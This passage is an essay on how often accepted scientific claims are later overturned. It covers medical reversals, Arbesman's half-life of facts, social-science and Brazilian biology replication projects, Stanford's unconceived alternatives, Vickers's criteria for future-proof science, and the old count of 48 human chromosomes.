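These shares are not the failure rate of medicine as a whole, because researchers rarely spend years testing a practice that nobody doubts, and editors choose which trials to print. Suppose doctors use 1,000 practices, of which 100 are useless. Researchers test 150 that they suspect, and 60 of those turn out to be useless. The trials then reverse 40% of the practices tested, although only 10% of all practices are useless.

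Still, these were accepted claims that failed. Guidelines recommended many of the practices, and patients underwent them. The failed claim was usually that a treatment helps a particular group of patients. The trial of stockings gave no reason to doubt what physiologists believe about how blood clots form.

### Arbesman and the half-life of facts

The 45-year figure became famous through *The Half-Life of Facts*, a 2012 book by Samuel Arbesman, who studies complex systems. Arbesman compared knowledge to uranium. Nobody can say when a particular uranium atom will decay, but a lump of uranium decays at a very regular rate. He argued that, similarly, we can't predict when scientists will give up a particular fact, but knowledge as a whole changes with some regularity.

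Arbesman's claim was milder than many versions of it. In FIRE's *So to Speak podcast transcript*, the interviewer suggests that almost every fact has been subject to revision or reversal, and Arbesman replies, "I wouldn't quite say it that strongly". He says that knowledge gets closer to the truth as it changes, and cites Asimov on the shape of the Earth. By contrast, Reason's *Half of the Facts You Know Are Probably Wrong* has a headline that goes well beyond the evidence. The article itself points out that the book relies on the study of hepatitis and cirrhosis for its rate of decay, and would have been stronger with more examples. (Arbesman did also cite two Australian surgeons who arrived at 45 years for the literature on surgery.)

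Other half-lives in circulation seem to measure how quickly people stop using books, not how quickly findings are shown to be false. Boing Boing's *The half life of facts* (2017) reported that in physics "half of all research findings will be disconfirmed within 13 years", and gave seven years for psychology. Havis, in *Book review*, reports nearly the same number for physics from Arbesman's book, 13.07 years, but as a half-life for textbooks, along with 9.17 years for mathematics. The mathematics figure is too short to be a half-life for truth, since mathematicians very rarely have to withdraw a theorem once they have checked its proof. Librarians wanted figures on book use in the 1970s, when they were running out of shelf space.

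Some critics had a more basic complaint, that beliefs change but facts do not. In the 1930s Arbesman's grandfather learned at dental school that humans have 48 chromosomes. Biologists recounted in the mid-1950s with better images and found 46, though the number in human cells had not changed.

Arbesman partly anticipated this. In a passage quoted by Porchlight Books' *The Half-Life of Facts*, he says he uses the word "fact" "in an intuitive way", for a bit of knowledge that may or may not be accurate. Replacing "facts" with "accepted beliefs" leaves most of his argument unchanged.

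The loose definition causes bigger problems in counting. *What are the chances this headline will still be true in 10 years?* (2013), a review on a statistics blog, criticizes the book for mixing changes in the world with changes in what we call things. Scientists renamed the brontosaurus "apatosaurus" because that name was older, and they learned nothing about dinosaurs by doing so. A city's population changes because of births and moves. The chromosome count changed because biologists had been wrong. Someone who puts all three in one list can't use it to estimate how often science is wrong.

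### Why a half-life cannot simply be extended

Physicists can apply the half-life of a uranium isotope as far into the future as they like, because its atoms are all alike and do not age. An atom that has lasted a billion years is as likely to decay tomorrow as one that formed this morning. Scientific claims differ from each other, so we have no reason to expect them to have a constant half-life.

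Suppose first that claims do have a constant half-life of 45 years. After *t* years, the share still standing is

2^(−*t*/45)

Now suppose instead that 60% of claims are permanent and the other 40% have a half-life of 10 years. The share still standing is then

0.6 + 0.4 × 2^(−*t*/10)

| Years since publication | Constant 45-year half-life | 60% permanent, 40% with a 10-year half-life |
|---|---|---|
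| 10 | 86% | 80% |
| 20 | 73% | 70% |
| 30 | 63% | 65% |
| 50 | 46% | 61% |
| 100 | 21% | 60% |
| 200 | 5% | 60% |

The two patterns stay within six percentage points of each other for the first 30 years. A researcher who followed 100 claims over that period would struggle to tell the patterns apart, because the margin of error for a sample of that size is about eight points. After two centuries, hardly any claims still stand under one pattern, while more than half do under the other.

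A claim's age also helps predict its survival in the mixture, but not with a constant half-life. With a constant half-life, a claim that has lasted 30 years has a 73% chance of lasting another 20, the same as a new claim. In the mixture, most of the weak claims have failed by then. About 92% of the 30-year-old claims are permanent, and a claim of that age has a 94% chance of lasting another 20 years. The 2013 review of Arbesman's book suggested that real claims may behave more like the mixture, with longer-accepted claims less likely to fail.

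Conclusions in the liver research apparently failed slowly at first and then much faster, the opposite of what the mixture predicts. After 20 years, about 86% of the conclusions from trials and nonrandomized studies still stood, more than the 73% that a constant half-life would leave. But Clough reports that after 50 years only 26% of all conclusions survived, when a constant half-life would have left 46%.

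Only conclusions published by 1950 could be 50 years old in 2000, and researchers did not identify the hepatitis B virus until the 1960s or the hepatitis C virus until 1989. The late collapse may therefore reflect the state of hepatitis research in the 1940s more than the effect of age, although medical conclusions may also become outdated as new treatments replace old ones. If the collapse mainly reflects that early research, a doctor can't use the curve to estimate how much of a 1995 article will still be true in 2045.

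### Repeating published studies

Repeating a study is a much quicker way to find out whether a finding holds up than waiting decades. A replication tests the same claim with new evidence, either from running the experiment again or from existing data that the original researchers did not use.

The largest recent project is SCORE, funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. It involved 865 researchers and drew on 3,900 papers from across the social sciences, according to the New York Times. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) report attempts to replicate 164 of these papers, all published between 2009 and 2018. They counted a replication as successful if it found a statistically significant effect in the original direction, meaning that chance alone would produce an effect that large less than 5% of the time.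 By this standard, 49% of the papers replicated. For another 40%, the replication found no clear effect, and for about 10% it found a significant effect in a different direction from the original.

The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, which reported in 2025, did the same for laboratory biology. It chose experiments that researchers in Brazil had published between 1998 and 2017 using three common methods: a test of whether cells are alive, a measure of gene activity, and a maze that tests anxiety in rodents. Laboratories across Brazil completed 143 replications. A committee that had not seen the results excluded 53, often because the laboratory had departed from the agreed procedure or used too few samples. The remaining replications covered 45 experiments. When the team pooled the results for each experiment, nine had a significant effect in the original direction.

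| Field | Papers or experiments repeated | Share with a significant effect in the original direction |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 13 | 63% |
| Political science | 15 | 52% |
| Sociology | 18 | 51% |
| Psychology | 58 | 49% |
| Business | 36 | 47% |
| Economics | 24 | 43% |
| Laboratory biology in Brazil | 45 | 20% |

The differences among the six social sciences are small enough to be due to chance. Education, for example, ranks highest, but on the basis of only 13 papers. The Brazilian figure is much lower, but results varied more than the team had planned for, so some replications had too little statistical power to detect a real effect. Among the 35 experiments with enough power, the success rate was 26%.

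Earlier projects had similar results. According to The New York Times, a team led by the psychologist Brian Nosek matched the original results of only 39 of 100 psychology papers in the early 2010s, and fewer than half of 50 cancer biology experiments later held up when checked. Reason reports that a team could reproduce six of 53 landmark papers in preclinical cancer research.

As with the counts of theories, the failure rate depends heavily on how one defines failure. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 measures of success and got rates from 29% to 75%. The highest rate came from combining the new data with the old and asking whether together they showed an effect, which is generous because the original result is part of the evidence used to test it. The lowest came from asking whether the original effect fell within the replication's margin of error. This test is strict, since a real effect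 fails it if the first study overstated the effect's size. The Brazilian laboratories' own judgments were more lenient than the statistical measures. In 19 of 45 cases, at least half the laboratories that repeated an experiment called it a success.

By almost every measure, the effects reported in the original studies were too large. In the social sciences, the typical correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10 when the studies were repeated. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that goes along with variation in the other, and that share fell from about 6% to 1%. In the Brazilian experiments, the typical difference between two groups fell from 80% to 8%.

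Some of the decline would have happened even if every researcher had been careful and honest. The projects selected only positive results, and a study is more likely to get a positive result when chance pushes its estimate up. Suppose an effect has a true size of 10, and 100 teams measure it with random errors. If only teams that get 15 or more can publish, every published estimate will be too high, and the replications will average 10.

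### New findings and settled knowledge

Journals publish many claims that most scientists never accept, so a replication rate of 49% doesn't imply that scientists will eventually overturn half of what they now believe. A new psychology paper usually reports what one team found on one occasion, and careful readers treat it that way. In the FIRE interview, Arbesman similarly distinguishes the core of science, which fills the textbooks and changes fairly slowly, from the frontier, where a lot changes and newspapers find most of their stories.

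A failed replication doesn't show that the original claim was false, either. Tyner and colleagues warn that a replication can miss a real effect by chance, because the researchers made a mistake, or because it differed from the original in a way nobody realized was important. They give the example of an American study from 2009 that showed people pictures or descriptions of President Obama, and ask whether a replication should use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. The answer depends on why Obama mattered to the result. A claim about voters could also have been true in 2009 and false ten years later. In Levins's terms, the old idea may "no longer hold good" or may never have done so, and we can't always tell which from a failed replication.

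A field's accepted findings can be reliable even when many of its new findings fail, as long as scientists filter the new findings before accepting them. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 new findings, of which 500 are true, and researchers try to replicate them all. The replications confirm 90% of the true findings and, by chance, 5% of the false ones. That makes 450 true findings and 25 false ones, so about 95% of the confirmed findings are true.

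| | True findings left | False findings left | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| On publication | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| After one replication | 450 | 25 | 95% |
| After two replications | 405 | about 1 | more than 99% |

In this field, more than half of published findings fail their first replication, but a textbook that included only findings confirmed twice would contain almost no errors.

Real fields fall short of this in two ways. The calculation assumes that false findings pass only by luck, and that their luck in one replication has no effect on the next. Tyner and colleagues point out that an original study and its replication may share a faulty measure or a misleading design. With a shared flaw, the same wrong answer can pass every time. They stress that a result can be perfectly replicable even if researchers interpret it wrongly. Caloric theorists, for example, could have repeated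 Laplace's calculation of the speed of sound any number of times without learning that heat is not a fluid.

People also do not always wait for replications. Herrera-Perez and colleagues say that doctors adopt many practices because of biological plausibility or support from non-randomized studies. The compression stockings reached national guidelines before anyone had done a large trial in stroke patients. Medical reversals are therefore a better guide than replication rates to how often people act on claims that later fail, but many of the reversed claims had never passed a demanding test.

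The chromosome count is closer to what pessimists have in mind. Biologists published the number 48, accepted it, printed it in textbooks and taught it for several decades. Counting again with the same blurry images might well have confirmed it. They corrected the number, which had been off by only two, when a new technique let them see the chromosomes more clearly.

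## Whether lasting claims can be identified now

A count of past failures can suggest how many of today's claims will fail, but not which ones. Two philosophers of science, Kyle Stanford and Peter Vickers, have tried to identify which claims we can expect to last. Stanford argues that, because of a weakness in scientists, we can't be confident that their most fundamental theories will last. Vickers argues that we can know a claim will last if scientists' agreement on it is strong and broad enough.

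### The problem of unconceived alternatives

Scientists often support a theory by ruling out its rivals, much as a doctor reaches a diagnosis by excluding other diseases. This works only if the right answer is on the list. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), Stanford argued that it often has not been. An unconceived alternative is a theory that fits the existing evidence as well as the accepted one but that nobody has yet thought of. His argument runs roughly like this:

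1. Scientists support many fundamental theories mainly by eliminating the rivals they can think of.
2. This is a good reason to believe the surviving theory only if they have probably not missed any serious rivals.
3. Past scientists repeatedly missed serious rivals that fitted the evidence of the time and that later scientists accepted.
4. Today's scientists are probably not much better at thinking of every serious rival.
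5. So they have probably missed some too, and eliminating the known rivals is not a good reason to believe today's fundamental theories.

Suppose scientists know of four theories, all equally likely, and there is a 20% chance that the truth is something nobody has thought of. Each known theory then starts at 20%. Experiments rule out three of them, but the unconceived theories fit the results as well as the survivor does. The survivor's probability rises only to 50%. If the chance of an unconceived truth had been 2%, the survivor's probability would have risen to 92%. Stanford uses his historical cases to argue that we should not assume this chance is small.

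In *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science*, Stanford (2015) argues that the problem of unconceived alternatives is harder for realists to answer than the older pessimistic induction. Realists can reply to the induction that today's theories are far more precise and successful than the discarded ones. They can less plausibly claim that today's scientists are more imaginative than the best of their predecessors.

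### Darwin, Galton and Weismann on heredity

Stanford's main evidence comes from nineteenth-century theories of heredity. In 1868 Charles Darwin proposed a theory he called pangenesis. It held that every part of the body throws off tiny particles called gemmules, which collect in the reproductive organs and grow into the same parts in the offspring. On this theory, a child has its mother's nose because her nose sent out gemmules.

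Darwin's cousin Francis Galton tested the idea by transfusing blood between rabbits of different colours. If gemmules travelled in the blood, the rabbits' offspring should have had mixed colouring, but they did not. Darwin replied that he had never said gemmules travel in the blood. By 1875 Galton thought instead that a fertilized egg contains a stock of hereditary elements, some of which develop into the body while the rest supply the next generation. On this view, a mother's nose and her child's are alike because both come from the same stock, not because one helped produce the other.

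Stanford argues that Darwin had not considered this kind of explanation, although it fitted the evidence he had. For example, it easily explains why some traits skip a generation. When Galton sent him the new theory, Darwin complained that it was extremely hard to understand.

August Weismann developed a similar view in 1892. He held that a hereditary substance, the germ-plasm, passes from the germ cells of one generation to those of the next. To explain how one egg can produce both nerve and muscle, he proposed that the dividing cells of an embryo share out the hereditary units until each type of cell has only the units it needs. Biologists now think that nearly every cell keeps a full set of genes and uses only some of them. According to Stanford, Weismann never thought of this possibility because he assumed that cells use up the hereditary material, as a cook uses up ingredients, rather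 than consulting it like a recipe.

This is good evidence that very able people can miss the next theory. It is less clear how strongly it supports pessimism about whether today's science will last. Within seven years, Galton found the alternative that Darwin had missed, and biologists have kept the idea that parents and children resemble each other because they share inherited material. They replaced Weismann's account of how cells become different, but his main point about inheritance has mostly survived.

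### Whether scientists have become better at finding alternatives

Peter Godfrey-Smith and Patrick Forber replied to Stanford in 2008 that a community may find alternatives that its individual members would miss. Scientific communities are now much larger and better connected than in Darwin's day. If each scientist has a 1% chance of thinking of some alternative, the chance that at least one of 20 scientists will think of it is 18%. With 1,000 scientists, the chance is more than 99.99%.

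The calculation assumes that scientists think independently, which is doubtful for people who learned from the same textbooks. It also assumes that somebody could have had the idea. *Conceiving the Inconceivable* (Buonocore, Margoni and Pero, 2023) separates alternatives that scientists could have conceived at the time from those they could not. Nobody in 1687 could have proposed general relativity, however many physicists there were, because mathematicians had not yet developed the geometry it uses.

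Sometimes scientists can list all the possible answers to a question. The number of chromosomes in a normal human cell must be a whole number, and nobody expects it to be 3 or 3,000. Scientists cannot list all the possible answers to what gravity is, so Stanford's argument about unconceived alternatives is much stronger there. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* goes further, arguing that history gives us no evidence of unconceived alternatives in any particular field. It still holds that realists need evidence that there probably are none.

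In the 2015 paper, Stanford answered Godfrey-Smith and Forber by arguing that science has become more conservative. Wealthy amateurs such as Darwin could pursue any idea they liked. From the mid-nineteenth century, most scientists needed their colleagues' approval to earn a living. After the Second World War, many also had to persuade a panel of other scientists to fund a project before they could start it. As projects grew, younger researchers spent longer working on the ideas of older ones.

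He cites figures on the US National Institutes of Health, where the median age at which researchers with PhDs first led a grant rose from 36 in 1980 to 42 in 2002. Researchers under 40 won more than half of the competitive awards in 1980 but less than 17% in 2003. In one experiment, reviewers rated invented studies of conventional treatments more highly than studies of unorthodox ones, even when the evidence was equally strong. An acting director of the institutes said that the system "probably provides disincentives to funding really transformative research".

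The figures are mostly from American medical research and end in the early 2000s. They make it plausible that unorthodox projects struggle to get funding, but a theorist can think of a new theory without a grant. Stanford admits it is hard to weigh these changes against the advantages of larger and more inclusive communities, but concludes that scientists today are more likely than their predecessors to miss alternatives. Levins also thought that institutions shape what scientists overlook, but he blamed class and commerce, whereas Stanford's problem could arise even if every reviewer were disinterested.

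Scientific realists have at least one good reason to support the search for radically different theories. If many people search hard for a rival to a theory and find none, we have more reason to believe the theory than if nobody had looked. Dellsén, in *Should Scientific Realists Embrace Theoretical Conservatism?*, considers the opposing view, which Stanford had attributed to realists, that such searches could be a waste of money if our best theories are nearly true.

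### Vickers's two criteria

Vickers calls a claim future-proof if scientists will never have good reason to reject it, however long science continues. He doesn't mean that it is as certain as a mathematical theorem, only that it is far beyond reasonable doubt. Since nobody can examine all the evidence for most scientific claims, he recommends looking at how far the people who know the evidence agree. Branch (2024), in *Peter Vickers. Identifying Future-Proof Science*, quotes two criteria from the 2022 book:

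1. Among the relevant scientists, 95% or more are prepared to state the claim "unambiguously and without caveats or hedging", and would call it an "established scientific fact" if someone asked them.
2. The relevant scientific community must include "a substantial diversity of perspectives".

In the abstract of *What is future-proof science?* (2022), the book's first chapter, Vickers also requires the community to be large and international. He says that nobody in the history of science has overturned a claim that met these criteria.

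In the interview *When is a Fact a Fact?*, Vickers tells Bacevic that he chose 95% agreement because scientists never agree completely. Some accept new ideas quickly while others resist them for years, and they differ in their politics and attitudes to risk. Bringing nearly all of them to the same view usually takes a huge amount of evidence. But as with Levins's models, agreement is strong evidence only if those who agree are not all making the same mistake.

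Vickers's book lists 30 specific claims that he considers established. They include "smoking causes cancer" and the claim that South America split from Africa between 120 and 160 million years ago. In *Don't we all believe in scientific facts?*, his reply to three reviewers, Vickers says that we can word a claim so that it survives any likely discovery. Researchers may learn much more about how smoking causes cancer without giving up the claim that it does.

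Such claims aren't trivial, but they last partly because they leave so much open. Vickers and Stanford therefore disagree less than they first appear to. Vickers says that even Stanford believes smoking causes cancer. Stanford's argument concerns theories about what the world is fundamentally made of or how it works, and few of those appear on Vickers's list.

*Second Level Evidence for Future Proof Science* argues that we cannot identify exactly which claims will last, because even after a successful prediction we may learn only later which part of the hypothesis was true. Vickers also doubts that successful predictions are enough to identify lasting claims, so he relies on agreement instead.

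### Forty-eight chromosomes

The old count of human chromosomes is probably the hardest case for Vickers. According to *History and evolution of cytogenetics* (Ferguson-Smith, 2015), Hans de Winiwarter reported 47 chromosomes in men and 48 in women in 1912. Theophilus Painter then found the Y chromosome and decided on 48 for both sexes, although he noted in 1923 that his best cells had only 46. By 1956, at least 40 other studies had agreed on 48.

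A better technique did not correct the chromosome count at first. In 1952 Tao-Chiuh Hsu discovered that a weak salt solution spreads the chromosomes apart and makes them easier to see. But *A History of the Discovery of Random X Chromosome Inactivation* reports that he counted 48 in 91 of 124 spleen cells and 46 in only 11. Two years later, in a passage quoted by the blog xefer (2010), the biologist Leo Sachs wrote that 48 could "now be considered as an established fact", which is almost the wording that Vickers's first criterion requires.

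Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan improved the technique further. They grew cells from human embryos, used a drug to stop them mid-division, and left them only briefly in the salt solution. In *The Chromosome Number of Man* (1956), they reported that all but four of 265 cells had 46 chromosomes. They learned that another team had suspended its work on human liver cells because it could not find all 48 chromosomes. They also thought that many published photographs of human chromosomes fitted a count of 46 better.

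Nobody surveyed biologists in 1954, but 95% of them would probably have called it a fact that humans have 48 chromosomes. Harper (2006), in *The discovery of the human chromosome number in Lund, 1955–1956*, says that people had believed it for more than 30 years. Vickers could more easily argue that the case fails the second criterion because the community was too small. Researchers in several countries had counted human chromosomes, but there were not many of them. That argument depends on the requirement that the community be large, which is in his abstract but not in the two criteria that Branch quotes.

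Stanford's problem does not explain this mistake, because anybody could have thought of 46, and Painter had seen it. Harper attributes the mistake partly to the influence of conclusions that scientists had already accepted. People who expected 48 apparently found ways to count 48. This is awkward for Vickers, because the agreement was producing further agreement. He also told Bacevic that later technology has never overturned a solid international consensus, but a new technique overturned this one.

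### Continental drift and the double helix

According to Branch, Vickers says that geologists' long rejection of continental drift met neither of his criteria. The history supports him, since opposition was strongest in the United States, while Alexander du Toit in South Africa and Arthur Holmes in Britain argued for drift. A worldwide survey of geologists might well have found that more than 5% took drift seriously.

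David Harker, one of the reviewers Vickers answered, worries that this was partly luck. If geologists elsewhere had shared the American view, a false claim might have met both criteria. Vickers replies that they did not share it, and that no false claim has ever met them both. But we want to use the criteria on new claims, so it matters how easily the criteria could have failed in the past.

Geologists came to accept continental drift in the 1960s, and satellites later let them measure it. Vickers treats that later measurement as a test of the consensus. He says scientists also agreed about viruses, the ring-shaped benzene molecule and DNA before they could observe them. These cases are his best evidence, because the observations could have proved the scientists wrong.

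James Watson and Francis Crick proposed the double helix in 1953. They relied on Rosalind Franklin's X-ray images and on Erwin Chargaff's finding that DNA contains equal amounts of adenine and thymine, and of guanine and cytosine. Two strands joined by pairing adenine with thymine and guanine with cytosine would explain the equal amounts. The proposal was excellent, but it could not have met the criteria in 1953 because most biologists had not yet had a chance to test it.

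The claim also survived a late challenge. In 1976 researchers in New Zealand suggested that the two strands might lie side by side instead of winding continuously around each other. Around 1980 crystallographers obtained detailed structures of short pieces of DNA and found double helices. One of the first twisted to the left, while Watson and Crick's model twists to the right. Biologists could therefore keep "DNA is a double helix" but not "DNA always twists to the right". The case supports Vickers, and it also shows that whether a claim lasts can depend on how it is worded.

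### Whether the criteria were fitted to the cases

Classical physics is the most obvious counterexample. In 1903 the physicist Albert Michelson wrote that the important laws of physics were so firmly established that the chance of anyone replacing them was "exceedingly remote". Einstein published special relativity two years later. Many physicists would presumably have called Newton's laws established facts, so Vickers needs his second criterion to exclude them.

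Vickers says that nineteenth-century physicists were at least 99% male, and mostly wealthy white men from a few Western countries. In the book he admits that this may look like a "cheap" way to escape counterexamples, and Branch agrees that it does. Branch also points out that the criterion requires different perspectives, but Vickers never defines them. Physicists who are all men could still disagree about a great deal, while a mixed group might share one perspective because they all learned physics from the same teachers.

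Vickers answers that he is "free to stipulate" that these physicists were not diverse enough. He offers the criteria as sufficient but not necessary for a claim to last, so he can make them as strict as he likes. He adds that a community with more women might have been more cautious, and cites research on overconfidence in men, including a study of stock-market investors. It is hard to see why female physicists with the same evidence would have doubted Newton, since nobody had yet thought of relativity.

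Vickers is right about the logic, but when he applied his strict criterion to classical physics and judged its community too narrow, he already knew that the physics had failed, and he had no separate measure of diversity to support that judgment. A rule without exceptions is not very impressive if we can adjust it after the fact to exclude them. Another reviewer, Inmaculada de Melo-Martín, worries that the reasoning is circular, because we seem to learn how much diversity is enough by looking at which claims last. Vickers replies that we can start from claims we can check in other ways, such as continental drift. This helps, though a community that got one answer right may have been lucky.

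The diversity criterion also shortens the usable historical record. If physicists in 1900 were not diverse enough, neither were most other scientists before the mid-twentieth century. "The entire history of science" then means mainly recent decades, and many claims from those decades have had little time to fail. Fahrbach's argument from the growth of science has a similar weakness.

It would also help to know how many claims have met the criteria. Suppose 30 independent claims met them long ago and none has failed. The true failure rate could still be as high as 10%. With 300 claims it could be as high as about 1%, and with 3,000 about 0.1%. Vickers says there has been enormous opportunity for failure, but he gives no count.

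### Oreskes on trusting science without calling it permanent

Vickers builds on the work of Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard. In *Why Trust Science?* (2019), Oreskes argued that no single scientific method makes science reliable, and that we should trust scientists because they study the world closely for a long time and criticise each other's claims. In her view, a consensus is valuable when it has survived this criticism, and more valuable if the critics have different backgrounds, because they are more likely to notice each other's assumptions.

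One of Oreskes's examples is Edward Clarke, a Harvard physician who argued in 1873 that higher education would harm women's fertility by taking energy away from their reproductive organs. The physician Mary Putnam Jacobi answered him with evidence from many more women than the handful he had described. Some of his critics were women who had received the education he warned about.

But Oreskes also wrote that "scientific truths are perishable". In a column for Scientific American, *If You Say ‘Science Is Right,’ You’re Wrong*, she criticises scientists who defend their work by insisting that it is simply right. She lists matters that scientists once thought settled, including the stability of continents and the cause of infectious disease. She compares calling science permanent to calling marriage permanent, when marriage has changed greatly since the sixteenth century. People who find out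 that scientists have exaggerated may trust them less.

Vickers objects that this humility becomes absurd if we apply it to everything, because we would have to doubt that the Sun is a star. Oreskes does not go quite that far. She says that we may feel confident about some conclusions, and that she knows of nobody who expects scientists to question the laws of thermodynamics soon, but she adds that physicists around 1900 did not expect to rethink their foundations either. That gives us good reason to be careful about fundamental physics, but little reason to be equally careful about whether the Sun is a star, because the evidence for that does not depend on any one theory of physics.

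For most decisions, the difference between very strong evidence and certainty hardly matters. Someone deciding whether to stop smoking needs to know that the evidence of harm is very strong, not that scientists will still accept that smoking is harmful in 5,000 years. De Melo-Martín asks what certainty gives us in practice that being pretty sure does not. Vickers's best example of a case where the difference matters is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose authors label many findings "high confidence" but state established facts without a label. One of them has asked where the boundary between the two lies.

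### Measuring agreement

Applying the first criterion requires finding out what scientists think. In a well-known 2004 attempt, Oreskes read the abstracts of 928 papers on global climate change. About three quarters accepted, openly or by implication, that humans were causing recent warming. The rest took no position, and none rejected it. This shows that the claim had hardly any published opposition, but not how many scientists would have called it a fact.

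For a survey published in 2009, Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman invited 10,257 Earth scientists to take part, and 3,146 replied. Of these, 82% said that human activity was a significant factor in changing global temperatures. Among specialists who published mainly on climate change, 75 of 77 said so.

| Group | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| All Earth scientists who replied | 82% |
| Specialists in climate change | 97% |

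Whether the claim passed the 95% threshold therefore depends on who counts as a relevant scientist. Even among the specialists, the true figure could have been about 91%, because the sample was so small.

Vickers has helped to set up an institute to run such surveys regularly. In a trial in June 2023, philosophers and sociologists in 12 countries emailed 20,085 scientists at their own institutions. They asked them to respond to the statement that science has put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. About a third replied. Vickers also put the statement to an audience of philosophers of science that year, and more than 95% agreed, although many of them do not call themselves scientific realists.

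A one-third response rate is good for an email survey, but it is still a problem when the threshold is as high as 95%. Suppose 97% of those who reply agree with a claim, while only 90% of those who ignore the email would have agreed. The true figure is then about 92%, so the survey would wrongly place the claim above the threshold.

Wording also matters, because it is much easier to agree that something is likely than to call it an established fact. Vickers and colleagues surveyed astrobiologists in 2024, and 87% of the 521 who replied agreed that life probably exists somewhere beyond Earth. Scientists also differ in how they use words like "true". Branch describes two equally firm defenders of evolution, one of whom titled a book *Why Evolution Is True* while the other worried about using the word "true" with religious readers.

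Some scientists dislike measuring consensus by counting opinions. Hawks, in *Consilience, convergence, and consensus*, reports that Holden Thorp, the editor of Science, thinks the public mistakes consensus for an opinion poll. Opponents can then try to discredit a consensus by finding a few scientists who disagree. Vickers's threshold allows for a few dissenters, but a survey cannot show whether the majority examined the evidence or repeated what they had learned, as many biologists did with the claim that humans have 48 chromosomes.

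Regular surveys could still test his criteria more fairly than the historical cases do. Researchers could define diversity in advance, publish a list of claims that meet both criteria now, and check every few decades whether scientists still accept them. They should also track claims with only 80% or 90% agreement, to see whether those are rejected more often.
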